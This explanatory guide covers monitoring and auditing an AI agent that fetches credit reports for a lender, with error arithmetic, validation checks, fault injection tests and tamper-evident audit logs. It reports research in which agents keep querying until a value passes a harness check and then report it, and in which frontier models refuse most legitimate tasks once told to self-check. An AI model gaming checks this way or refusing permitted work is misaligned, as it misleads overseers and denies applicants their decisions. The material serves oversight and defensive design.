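Telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value also did little when data were partial. It reduced the overall fabrication rate to 13.7%, but the rate with partial data stayed at about 40%. Letting the model reason before it acts seems more useful, since the fabrication rate with partial data rose from 38% to 52% when the researchers removed that step.

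None of these tasks involved credit data, and the four agents did not include the strongest models of 2026, so the exact rates probably do not apply to a lender. The advantage of a refusal over partial data is more likely to apply, because it appeared with all four models, although the difference was only four percentage points for the smallest model.

### How errors accumulate across calls

A single application can require several calls, for example for the credit report, identity data and a bank's income records. Let p be the probability that one call returns a silent error and k the number of calls. If the errors are independent, the probability that one call is correct is 1 − p, and the probability that all k are correct is (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one error is therefore:

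1 − (1 − p)^k

With an error rate of 1% and five calls:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If 1% of calls return a silent error and each application needs five calls, about 490 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications will have at least one error. With two calls, about 199 would, so the lender has good reason to remove calls that the decision does not need. Most of these errors will not move an applicant across the 40% limit, but if one in five does, the lender makes about 98 wrong decisions a month. The 1% and the one in five are invented, but the lender can estimate both from its monthly sample.

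The formula fails when a bureau has a fault that affects many requests at once. Suppose 12% of a bureau's scores are wrong, as Freddie Mac's alert suggested for Equifax, and a lender fetches each applicant's score at three stages. The formula puts the share of applications with an error at 1 − 0.88³ ≈ 32%. But if the same people's scores are wrong every time, the true share is 12%.

A shared fault also concentrates the damage in short periods. With independent errors, the lender would have close to 490 affected applications every month, rarely varying by more than about 45. With a shared fault, there could be almost none for years and then hundreds in a few weeks. The Equifax error covered 15 working days up to 6 April, and this lender would receive about 7,200 applications in that time. If it used those scores and 12% of them were wrong, 864 applications would be affected.

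Asking the same bureau again offers little protection against a fault like this. If each call had an independent 1% chance of error, two calls would both be wrong only 0.01% of the time. With a shared fault, the second response repeats the first, and their agreement makes the wrong value look more reliable. A different bureau provides better evidence, but it can also be wrong if both bureaus got their data from the same creditor. If the finance company told all three national bureaus that the first applicant's car loan was still open, all three reports would show the same $390 payment.

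## Checking data before the agent uses them

Language models often accept a wrong tool result even when they can solve the problem themselves. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested models that solved about nine in ten problems on their own. When a tool returned a corrupted answer, they adopted it on 49.1% to 60.2% of the problems they had solved correctly without the tool. The lender should therefore use ordinary code to check each credit report before the model or the ratio calculator receives it.

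### Six checks in order

The credit-report server can run these checks on every response:

| Check | Example of a failure | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Schema and units | A payment is missing, or reads 39000 because it is in cents | A wrong value in the right format |
| 2. Identity match | The date of birth differs from the one on the application | Another person's loan in the right person's file |
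| 3. Date of the data | The report is a month old, or a creditor has not updated an account for 60 days | A wrong entry that the creditor repeats every month; a loan too new to appear |
| 4. Completeness | The summary states nine accounts, but the response contains six | Debts that nobody reported; a summary that counts only the accounts returned |
| 5. Consistency between fields | An account closed before it opened | Errors that agree with each other, such as a repaid loan with an open status and a monthly payment |
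| 6. Second source | A letter confirms that the applicant repaid a loan that the report lists as open | An error that both sources got from the same creditor |

The order of the checks matters because the code has to read dates before it can compare them, and counting accounts is useless if they belong to the wrong person. The second source comes last because the lender has to ask the applicant for a document or pay for another report, while the other checks use data the lender already has.

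Some mismatches are harmless. An applicant who recently married may have a different surname in her credit file, so an employee should review a mismatched name. If the Social Security number doesn't match, the server should withhold the report from the model.

The server should also check the schema and the number of accounts before and after the wrapper converts the bureau's response, because the wrapper can lose data.

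Suppose a third applicant also earns $5,000 a month. The summary of her report states that she has nine open accounts, but the response contains only six, with total payments of $1,500. Her ratio appears to be 30%, but if the three missing accounts cost more than $500 a month, it is really above 40%. The report passes the first three checks and fails the fourth. The server tries to fetch the rest of the same report. If it cannot, the harness does not run the calculator, and the agent receives this message:

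```
{"status": "withheld",
 "reason": "summary states 9 open accounts, response contains 6",
 "debt_to_income": null,
 "next_step": "an employee has the case"}
```

The harness also withholds the six accounts, because the model could otherwise add up their payments itself.

### Documented values and learned rules

The schema check should cover the lender's request as well as the bureau's response. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent 219 altered requests to commercial APIs from 27 vendors. When the API's schema contained a rule that software could check, such as a list of allowed values, all 111 invalid requests produced a clear error. When the rule appeared only in the written description, 44 of 61 failed silently.

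In one people-search API, a search for the seniority level "vp" returned 28,417 people, while "vice_president" returned zero results and no error. An agent could reasonably conclude that no such people existed. An empty list of accounts in a credit report is also ambiguous, because the applicant may never have borrowed or the bureau may have misunderstood the request. The server should accept an empty list only if the bureau explicitly confirms that the person has no accounts.

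When Li and colleagues added the list of allowed values to the schema that the models saw, failed calls dropped from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The lender can add this list to its own tool description without waiting for the bureau to change anything.

A programmer can write rules about how fields relate to each other, or a program can derive them from past data. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that derives them from correct tool results. The program looks for patterns such as a number that is always positive or a date that always precedes another, and keeps a pattern only if every example fits it and there are enough examples. On difficult multi-step tasks, the resulting rules caught 79.6% of silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of correct results. Among faults modelled on real incidents, the rules caught only 46% of those outside the kinds of pattern the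 program looks for.

With a false-alarm rate of 1.39%, the program would stop 139 correct reports a month at this lender, and an employee would spend 46 hours handling them at 20 minutes each. Some false alarms are easy to foresee. For example, if every card in the examples has a balance, the program may learn that monthly payments are always positive and then flag an applicant who owes nothing on her card.

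### SilentGuard and the count identity

Some wrong responses are consistent in every field, so no check on the response alone can find the error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes SilentGuard, a system that sends extra queries to test whether the API answered the original one.

The researchers first measured how common such failures are by sending requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Eleven returned a success code with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one mistake. Ten of them ignored a misnamed filter, including ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. Six of the 14 APIs whose page limits the researchers could test silently returned fewer records than requested, much as the bureau did for the third applicant.

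SilentGuard's main check relies on an invariant, a property that every correct result must have. Suppose a catalogue contains 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control and 30 did not. If N is the count that the API returns, then:

N(tumour and passed) + N(tumour and not passed) = N(tumour)

90 + 30 = 120

If the API does not apply the quality filter, it returns 120 for each of the first two queries. Their sum is then 240 instead of 120, which proves that the API did not run the queries as written. The agent still can't tell from the sum that the correct count is 90.

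This count identity is an exact check, because any API that applies its filters correctly must pass it. It does assume that no record has a missing value and that the total does not change between queries. A learned check, such as a rule from Panthi and Abdelfattah's program, has held on past examples but may fail on a correct result. SilentGuard estimates how often that will happen from n, the number of correct examples on which the rule held:

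estimated false-alarm rate = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

SilentGuard uses a learned rule to withhold data only if the rule's estimated failure rate is 1% or less, which takes at least 98 examples. A rule that held on 18 examples has an estimated failure rate of 5%, which is too high.

When a result fails a check, the harness repeats the call once. If the new result also fails and the check is exact, the harness withholds the value. If the check is learned, the harness passes the value to the agent with a warning. If the agent still answers with an unverified count, the harness rejects the answer up to twice and then reports that the count cannot be determined.

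### Evidence, permission to abstain and enforcement

Dip and colleagues compared several ways of acting on the count check. Agents had to find how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, using an API that returned only counts. The injected faults repeated on every call. These are the averages for seven open-weight models:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers when there was a fault | Range across models | Correct answers when there was no fault |
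|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warning plus permission to abstain | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Harness withholds the value | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The warning barely helped, though the agents' answers often reflected it. Their stated confidence averaged 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 when there was no fault, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still gave a count, because models tend to respond as if the user wants one. Explicitly allowing them to say that the count could not be determined helped a lot.

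Permission helps only when agents have evidence that the data may be wrong. The same permission without a check left 73.3% of answers wrong, because the agents had no reason to doubt the count. Similarly, in RetryRealistic, an instruction to report unavailable data did little when agents received only part of a table. When a second model judged each response and could block it, 70.8% of answers were still wrong, but this fell to 6.1% when that model could also see the results of the extra queries.

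Enforcing the check makes the outcome depend less on the model. Even with a warning and permission to abstain, one model gave wrong answers in 59% of faulted runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three frontier models in a later test, was wrong in 89.4% of faulted runs without a guard and in none with SilentGuard. The frontier models also rarely gave wrong answers when told to run the check themselves, but the share of fault-free tasks they got right fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they refused to answer most of them.

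The harness should also hide from the agent any value that fails the check. When it accepted only verified counts but left the failed one visible, the open-weight models gave wrong answers in 8.8% of faulted runs. In about half of the runs with wrong answers, the agent had kept trying other queries until one passed the check, then reported that count.

SilentGuard's main drawback is that it abstains instead of recovering the right answer. When there was a fault, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. A version that repaired the count by another route got 57.3% right on the faults it was designed for, but on six new kinds of fault it marked 49 wrong counts as verified. For a lender, a wrong ratio marked as verified is worse than no ratio, because employees have been told to trust it.

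SilentGuard also misses faults that leave the invariant true. Suppose the filter for "passed" also matches ten samples marked "passed with warnings", which should not count. The API then counts 100 samples as passed and 20 as not passed, which still add up to 120. On the six new kinds of fault, SilentGuard's harness reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

Researchers tested SilentGuard on nine real APIs by giving agents documentation with a misnamed filter. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. A much simpler check, which rejects any parameter that the API does not document, did just as well on its own (21.0%).

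### Which checks suit credit reports

The lender can use the parameter check unchanged because it needs no extra request. The count identity does not work here because a bureau returns one person's file, not the number of people who meet certain conditions. Each extra query could also cost money and count as an inquiry. Two more requests per application would add 20,000 requests a month, costing $40,000 at a hypothetical price of $2 each, and would exceed the lender's limit of one soft inquiry per application.

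Dip and colleagues classified 84 operations in 13 public APIs. An exact check was possible for all 43 operations that searched or listed records, but for only 5 of the 16 that looked up a record by its identifier. A request for a credit report is more like a lookup than a search.

The lender can still run exact checks within a single report. The number of accounts must match the stated total, and the payments must add up to any total the bureau gives. No account should appear twice. If the lender asked only for open accounts, every account must be open, which would catch an API that ignores this filter. These checks are weaker than SilentGuard's extra queries. If the bureau counts the accounts after it truncates the list, the third applicant's summary will show six accounts and her report will pass.

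If the bureau has a test environment with invented people, the lender can send extra queries there. If requests for open and closed accounts return the same records, the API is ignoring the filter. In Dip and colleagues' tests, changing a filter's value in this way exposed 26 of 28 ignored filters. This check can find a fault in the API without creating a credit inquiry, but it can't find an error in a real applicant's file.

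### When to retry, switch bureau, abstain or refer

In the RITE experiments, a repeated call always returned the correct value, but real faults often persist across repeated calls. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, classified failures reported for public Model Context Protocol servers. Of the failures they used for testing, 91.3% recurred on every call until someone fixed the cause. The true share is probably lower, because people are less likely to report a fault that goes away.

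A retry can also repeat an action that has already taken effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted agents' actions on test services, sometimes after the service had made a change but before the agent's software recorded it. Simple set-ups made the same change twice in 117 of 200 tests of crashes and repeated requests. A system that logged each action in advance and gave it a fixed identifier made no duplicate changes. But preventing duplicates did not show whether the first request had worked. When Xu turned off the step that checks this with the service, all 100 outcomes after such a crash remained unknown.

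For the lender, the duplicate would be a second inquiry. Its rules could be:

| Problem | Action |
|---|---|
| The bureau rejects the request and confirms that it recorded no inquiry | Wait, then retry once |
| No answer arrives | Do not retry; look up the request by its identifier, or have an employee ask the bureau |
| Accounts are missing | Fetch the rest of the same report if this creates no new inquiry; otherwise withhold the ratio and refer the case |
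| Another exact check fails | Withhold the report from the agent and refer the case |
| A learned check fails | Pause the case and show an employee the data and the broken rule |
| The bureau is out of service or cannot supply a complete report | Refer the case to an employee, who may authorise a request to another bureau |
| A document contradicts the report | Refer the case with both versions |

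The first rule requires a small change to the permission policy, which counts an inquiry as soon as the server sends the request. The server should restore the allowance if the bureau confirms that it did not record an inquiry.

An employee should switch bureaus only because a report is unavailable or has failed a check, not because of the ratio it produces. The new request also needs a permissible purpose and creates an inquiry at the second bureau.

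When the system abstains, it should record the ratio as undetermined and name the failed check. If it recorded zero instead, it would apply the 40% rule as if the applicant had no debts. It also should not refuse her automatically, because she may qualify and the fault is not hers.

An incomplete report can still set a minimum for an applicant's ratio. If the six accounts in the third applicant's report had payments totaling $2,100 and those entries were correct, her ratio would be at least 42%, whatever the missing accounts contained. If the payments totaled $1,500, her ratio could be above or below the limit.

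### When two bureaus disagree

Two bureaus can report different scores for the same person without either having made an error, because they hold different data and, as the CFPB notes, a score can vary with the day it is calculated. To look for errors, the lender should compare the accounts in the two reports instead of the scores.

Comparing only the total payments can also mislead. Suppose both bureaus report payments of $1,900 a month for an applicant who earns $5,000 a month, which gives a debt-to-income ratio of 38%. Accounts with payments totaling $1,750 appear in both reports, but each report also lists a $150-a-month loan that the other lacks. If both loans are real, the applicant pays $2,050 a month and her ratio is 41%.

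The code can therefore calculate two ratios. The low ratio includes only the accounts that both bureaus list and uses the smaller payment where they differ. The high ratio includes every account that either bureau lists and uses the larger payment. If both ratios are on the same side of the 40% limit, the disagreement does not affect the outcome. If the limit falls between them, as it does here with 35% and 41%, an employee should find out which accounts are real.

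The lender should not average two reports that disagree. If one bureau still lists the first applicant's repaid car loan and a second has removed it, her ratios are 42.8% and 35%. Their average, 38.9%, would get her approved, but this assumes she still owes half of each car payment. A call to the finance company would establish whether she still owes anything on the loan. Comparing the reports will not reveal the error if both bureaus still list the loan.

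### Testing the system with injected faults

The lender can test these rules with a fault injector, a program that sits between the agent and a service and alters the responses. Iannillo and colleagues built one for the Model Context Protocol that can change a value, return an error, or delay or withhold a response, either once, on every call or in bursts. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) instead uses a simple wrapper around each tool call. The lender should place its injector between the credit-report server and a simulated bureau with invented files, so that each fault passes through the wrapper and the checks.

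| Injected fault | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| Cut the list from nine accounts to six | The harness withholds the ratio |
| Give payments in cents | The schema and units check fails |
| Return the file of the applicant's brother | The server withholds the report |
| Record the inquiry but send no answer | The simulated bureau receives one request, not two |
| List a repaid loan as open, with a repayment letter in the application file | An employee receives both ratios |
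| Cut the list and change the summary to match | No check fails, and the developers record a known gap |

The tests should also include correct reports, to measure false alarms. Most of the faults should be plausible but wrong data, because agents handle it worst. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests for each fault in running a tool, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each data-quality fault.

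The lender should run the full set of tests before release and after every change to the model, its instructions, the wrapper or the bureau's API. A new model can handle faults worse even if it is better at ordinary tasks. Iannillo and colleagues found that injected faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Of the two related models they tested, the larger did not keep a greater share of its score than the smaller, though neither was a frontier model. A bureau may change its API without notice, so the lender should also request a known test file every day and compare the response with the expected one.

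The test log should show when the agent received evidence against the wrong value. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 runs in which an agent relied on an injected error and also received contrary evidence. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 runs and afterwards in 27. If the lender's agent reports a ratio of 42.8% before it opens the repayment letter, the developers should reorder the steps. If it reports the ratio after reading the letter, they need a better model or a check in code.

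### How many test runs are enough

Suppose the lender replays 300 past applications, chosen at random, and the system handles every one correctly. If p is the true failure rate and the runs are independent, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

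A rate of 1% would mean about 100 wrongly handled applications a month. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to show it. One failure in those runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate how many flawless runs an agent needs before it may act without approval. The table gives its results, along with rows for 1% and 0.1%:

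| Highest acceptable failure rate | Flawless runs needed | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 2% | 149 | 200 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |

The last column applies only if the test uses ordinary applications. If all 300 runs contain an injected fault, the 1% is the failure rate among applications with such a fault. The earlier estimate was 490 of those a month, so the lender would expect about five failures a month.

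Running 30 files ten times each does not give 300 independent results. If the outcome depends entirely on the file, the lender has only 30 independent results, too few to rule out a rate of 9.5%. Repeated runs are still useful because an agent can handle the same file differently each time. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), one model's single-attempt success rate on airline tasks was 29.6%, but it succeeded in all five attempts on only 8.0% of the tasks.

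The result also applies only to the mix of cases in the test, a condition that *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes in its definition of reliability. If nearly all the files belong to salaried applicants, the test provides little evidence about self-employed applicants.

Testing many kinds of fault also makes it more likely that the system will pass on one of them by luck. If it failed 1% of the time on each of 20 kinds, and each kind were tested 300 times, about one kind would show no failures.

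Only the steps that involve a model need such large samples. The code that compares nine accounts with six gives the same result every time, so a few tests of each rule are enough. If a model step fails, the developers should test the fix on new files, because it may work only on the files they used to develop it.

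## Recording what the agent did

Testing can't find every fault before release, so the lender also needs a record of each decision. When the applicant with the repaid car loan complains three months after the lender refused her, it can't tell where the error arose without that record.

An audit trail is good enough if someone outside the team that built the system can use it to reconstruct a single decision without rerunning the model. They should be able to tell what the agent requested, received, proposed and did, and under whose authority. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical details, such as data versions, to the people responsible for approving them. The trail also has to work with partial information, because no single organisation controls every stage of a language model's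 development and use. The lender cannot see how the bureau matched a loan to a person or how the developer trained the model, so the lender should record exactly what it received from each.

Surapani and colleagues also want people to be able to contest an agent's actions afterwards. For each tool call, they distinguish the history of who passed authority to whom from the history of where the information came from, and the record needs to include both. In the worked case, the authority comes from the applicant, while the information about the car loan comes from the finance company through the bureau.

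### The record for one application

This invented record covers the example applicant's refusal:

| Field | Entry for application A-1042 |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Applicant 7731 applied through her own login; the fixed workflow requested the report; the exception agent handled her repayment letter |
| Permission | Policy version 7 allowed one soft inquiry at 10:14 on 5 October 2026 |
| Purpose | A credit transaction under section 1681b: the personal loan she applied for |
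| Model, prompt and code | The model requested, the model that answered, and the versions of the prompt, tool descriptions, wrapper and calculator |
| Exact request | A soft inquiry on the applicant in the file, with the bureau's reference number and a stored copy |
| Response | Stored copies of the report as the bureau sent it, as the wrapper converted it and as the model received it, with a fingerprint of each |
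| Checks run | Five passed; the sixth failed because the repayment letter contradicts the report |
| Refused calls | A second report, because the application had already had its one soft inquiry |
| Draft | Ratios of 42.8% with the car loan and 35% without it; a refusal letter that calls the loan "unpaid" |
| Human change | Employee 17 did not open the repayment letter; she changed "unpaid" to "listed as open" and released the refusal at 15:42 on 7 October |
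| Final action | The system sent the letter at 16:05 on 7 October, with a stored copy and its fingerprint |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value that a program computes from a file. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, changing one digit in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. A lender can therefore use a fingerprint to check that a stored report is unchanged. But nobody can recover the report from its fingerprint, so a lender that kept only the fingerprint still couldn't answer the applicant's complaint.

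A reviewer can locate the fault by comparing the three copies of the report. If the bureau's original lists the car loan as open, the error came from the bureau or the finance company. If the original marks the loan as repaid but the converted copy does not, the wrapper dropped the field. If all three are correct, the fault arose in a later step. In this case the original lists the loan as open, and the employee released the refusal without opening the letter that contradicted that listing.

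The entry for the employee needs more than a name. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It lists better evidence: the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, how to escalate a case, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The lender can store the general rules once and cite their version number in each record.

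The harness should record the agent's actions using code that wraps every tool call. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) calls this design an action audit trail, which adds an entry before and after each call and whenever a call fails. The entry before the call is especially useful if the bureau never answers, because it shows that the harness was about to send a request. Using the same code for every tool also makes developers less likely to add a tool and forget to log its calls.

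Even a complete record can be hard to use if a reviewer has to read hundreds of events to find the few that mattered. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes graphs that link an agent's conclusions to the actions and files that support them. The paper demonstrates the method on data analysis and coding, not lending, but the lender can link its figures in the same way. The 42.8% in the letter would link to the calculator's output, the output to the list of payments, and the list to the bureau's response, so a reviewer could check the figure in minutes.

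### Why the model's explanation is not enough

Yu's design also records the model's reasoning, so that a reviewer can see why the agent acted. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave out the reasoning and record only the action the model proposed. They argue that reasoning text varies between providers and model versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns. A provider's contract may also forbid customers from logging it.

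The main problem for the lender is that the same model also writes the explanation. If the wrapper drops the field that marks the car loan as repaid, the model never receives it and will describe the loan as open. The model can also misdescribe the data it does receive. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, an agent that had received half of a sales table described its total as covering "all rows." Only a record of the tool's response could show that rows were missing.

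If its contract allows, the lender can still store the model's explanation, which may help developers find a confusing instruction. The lender should label the explanation as model output and keep it separate from the harness's entries.

Rerunning the model is not a reliable way to reconstruct a decision. The model chooses its words partly at random, and setting a seed, a number that controls the random choices, makes the same result only "more likely", according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The provider may also have replaced the model, and the bureau may have changed its file.

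Rerunning the model can hide the original error. Suppose the model matches a repayment letter to the correct account nine times out of ten. If the original run failed, a new run still has a 90% chance of finding the correct account, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that the system had worked. The lender can safely rerun the ratio calculator, which is ordinary code, but it has to store the model's original output.

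### Linking records across agents and companies

The harness, the credit-report server and the letter system may keep separate logs. To connect the events, a reviewer needs an identifier that appears in all three logs. The application number is not enough on its own, because the workflow and the agent can run several times for one application.

A common solution is to give each run a trace identifier and pass it along with every call. The Model Context Protocol has a convention for carrying this information in a tool call's metadata, in a field called "traceparent." An example value is:

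```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two digits give the format version. The long string after them identifies the whole run, the shorter string identifies the operation that made this call, and the last two digits show whether the caller may have recorded the call. If a sub-agent makes another call, it keeps the long string and replaces the shorter one with the identifier of its own operation. A reviewer can then work out the order of the calls and which agent started each one.

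The convention also supports a "baggage" field for extra information. The lender should not put the applicant's name or Social Security number there, because software can pass this field on to other companies that don't need those details.

A bureau with an older API may ignore the trace identifier. In that case, the lender can store the bureau's reference number next to its own identifier so both companies can find the same request. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend more evidence when two companies' agents work together. The receiving agent's record should include a fingerprint of the event that led to the request and a description of the authority the agent received. A signed token should confirm that authority, because anyone can copy an identifier.

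### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names and formats for the data software produces about its own operation. In OpenTelemetry, a span is the record of one operation. The project's conventions for AI systems let a lender combine data from several suppliers without translating each supplier's field names.

The span for a tool call can include the tool's name, the call's ID, its arguments and its result. The span for a model call has separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response, so a reviewer may be able to tell if a provider switched models. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add fields for the agent's ID and version and the conversation's ID.

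These fields cover much of the lender's record, but the default settings leave out the most important data. OpenTelemetry advises software not to record instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often sensitive and large. Tool arguments and results are also optional. A lender that used the defaults could show that its agent had requested a credit report, but not what the report contained.

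The conventions also allow software to shorten long messages. A reviewer who found 10 accounts in a shortened log could not tell whether the model had received 10 or 13. Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of traces to save money. If this lender kept one in ten, it would have no trace for about 9,000 of its 10,000 monthly applications. The lender can use a sample to measure the system's speed, but it needs an audit record for every decision.

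TinyFish, an AI company, notes in its newsletter that the agent's identifier and version show which software ran, but an auditor also wants to know who authorised it, under what limits, and whether the agent stayed within them. The lender therefore has to add its own fields for the permissible purpose, the policy version and the employee's decision.

The standard is also still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The lender can use the conventions now, but should include the version in each record so that a reviewer two years later can interpret the fields.

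### How a hash chain reveals a change

An ordinary log is weak evidence in a dispute if the lender can edit it. After the applicant complains, someone could change the record to make it look as if the employee had opened the repayment letter. A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect by including the previous hash in the calculation of the next one:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the current record and h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous record. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value such as zero.

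Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the current record and keeps the last three digits. The function is too simple to be secure, but it shows how changing one record changes the hashes that follow.

| Record | Number used | Original hash | Hash after someone alters record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
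| 1. Report received, with payments of $2,140 | 2140 | 140 | 140 |
| 2. Employee opens 0 documents, later altered to 2 | 0, then 2 | 980 | 982 |
| 3. Employee releases the refusal at 15:42 | 1542 | 402 | 416 |
| 4. System sends the letter at 16:05 | 1605 | 419 | 517 |

The original hash of record 2 is 7 × 140 + 0 = 980. After the change, the same calculation gives 982, which doesn't match the stored 980. To hide the change, the person would have to replace that hash and the two after it.

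Someone with full control of the log could do that, because anyone can run the hash function, and the new chain would be consistent. The lender can guard against this by giving the latest hash to someone outside the company. If an auditor received 419 on the day of the refusal and the chain now ends in 517, someone has changed the log.

### What the chain does not prove

A hash chain does not show that a record was true when the harness wrote it. If the lender's software marks a document as opened whenever its name appears on the employee's screen, the record could state that she opened two documents when she opened neither. The chain would preserve this false statement, as it would a wrong account from the bureau or a wrong purpose a developer typed into the code.

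The chain does not reveal that records are missing from the end either. If someone deletes records 3 and 4, the remaining hashes are still 140 and 980, and both are correct. A reviewer needs the latest hash or the number of records from another source to notice the deletion.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a developer's test script uses the bureau's key without going through the credit-report server, the server's log will pass the hash check but omit those inquiries. The lender can look for such gaps by comparing its log with the bureau's monthly invoice. If the bureau charged for 10,004 inquiries and the log contains 10,000, the lender should trace the four missing inquiries.

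### Agent Flight Recorder

In September 2026, Bindschaedler and colleagues published a system that combines a hash chain with further protection. Each entry covers eight subjects: the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, its effects, the data sources, the code versions, and any delegation between agents. Recording both the proposed action and what ran helps the lender, because the model's call does not show whose report the server requested. The lender would still need to add the legal purpose, which none of the eight subjects specifically covers.

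The researchers also recommend that a human approval include a cryptographic signature tied to the specific action. Otherwise the record contains only a name that the software wrote, and an employee could reasonably deny having approved a particular refusal.

The recorder groups events into batches. It hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root. In a batch of 100 events, the lender can prove that one event belongs to the batch by providing seven other hashes, without revealing the other 99 events. The recorder then links each batch's root to the previous batch and can publish the result outside the company, a step the researchers call anchoring. They published it to a blockchain, a shared public ledger whose past entries are very difficult to change.

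To test detection, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten chosen positions. They edited, deleted and reordered entries, and created forks, in which one party shows different histories to different people.

| Kind of tampering | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
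| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain's detection rate was 90% because it missed only edits to the last entry in the log, which was one of the ten positions tested. Each entry in this design stores the hash of the one before it, so no later entry can be used to check the last one. The batches close this gap because they also store a hash of every entry. Detecting a fork requires a commitment outside the log, since each version of the history is consistent on its own.

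The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. About one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because the system had to close a batch and prepare the blockchain transaction. If each of the lender's applications produced 20 events, the system would typically add about one millisecond of processing per application. It would store about 102 megabytes a month, not counting separate copies of credit reports and other documents, so neither processing time nor storage is a good reason to leave the log unprotected.

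Structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search for policy checks in the plain-text log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search by field in the structured log returned only the relevant event. However, the researchers wrote the scenarios and the searches, and they compared their system only with plain-text logs, so a lender that already has a good audit database should expect a smaller benefit.

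Most of the test data was artificial. The researchers also measured the recorder's overhead on 38 events from real coding agents and found the same general pattern, but they did not test it on credit decisions. They acknowledge that the recorder cannot guarantee that records are genuine if they were made after an attacker took full control of the computer. It still protects earlier records if the lender has kept copies of the data elsewhere.

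### Whether outside anchoring needs a blockchain

The lender can anchor its log without a blockchain by sending the log's latest hash to an outside party that will keep it unchanged and can show when it arrived. That party could be an auditor, a timestamping service that signs the hash together with the time, or a public transparency log that lets others check that entries remain in place.

Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that for internal audits, a hash chain is enough if the lender keeps it in storage where no one can change or delete entries. If the parties have agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. The researchers did not build and test these alternatives, so their experiment does not show that a blockchain detects tampering better than they do.

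A public blockchain is most useful when companies in a dispute have not already agreed on someone they all trust. Cost is not a major obstacle. From measured usage and assumed prices, the researchers estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs $2.30 on a cheaper network that runs on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For the lender's assumed 200,000 events a month, the monthly cost would be $4.60 or $13,770.

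A blockchain would add little for this lender, because its supervisor or a court can accept evidence from an independent auditor. The applicant could not reconstruct her refusal from the blockchain, which contains only a hash. She would still need the lender to give her the record and the proof that it belongs to the batch.

How often the lender anchors its log matters more than where, because someone could rewrite any records made since the last anchor without contradicting it. With 200,000 events spread evenly over 21 eight-hour working days, the lender would fill a batch of 100 about every five minutes. Anchoring once a day would leave up to a day's records open to rewriting. A timestamp every hour seems a reasonable compromise for decisions that people may dispute months later.

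### How long the lender must keep the record

Regulation B, a US federal rule against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months after they notify the applicant of the decision. The records include the application, the information used to evaluate it, the notice and any statement of reasons. The rule applies to both approvals and refusals. If a lender learns that it is under investigation for a possible violation, it must keep the relevant records until the matter is resolved.

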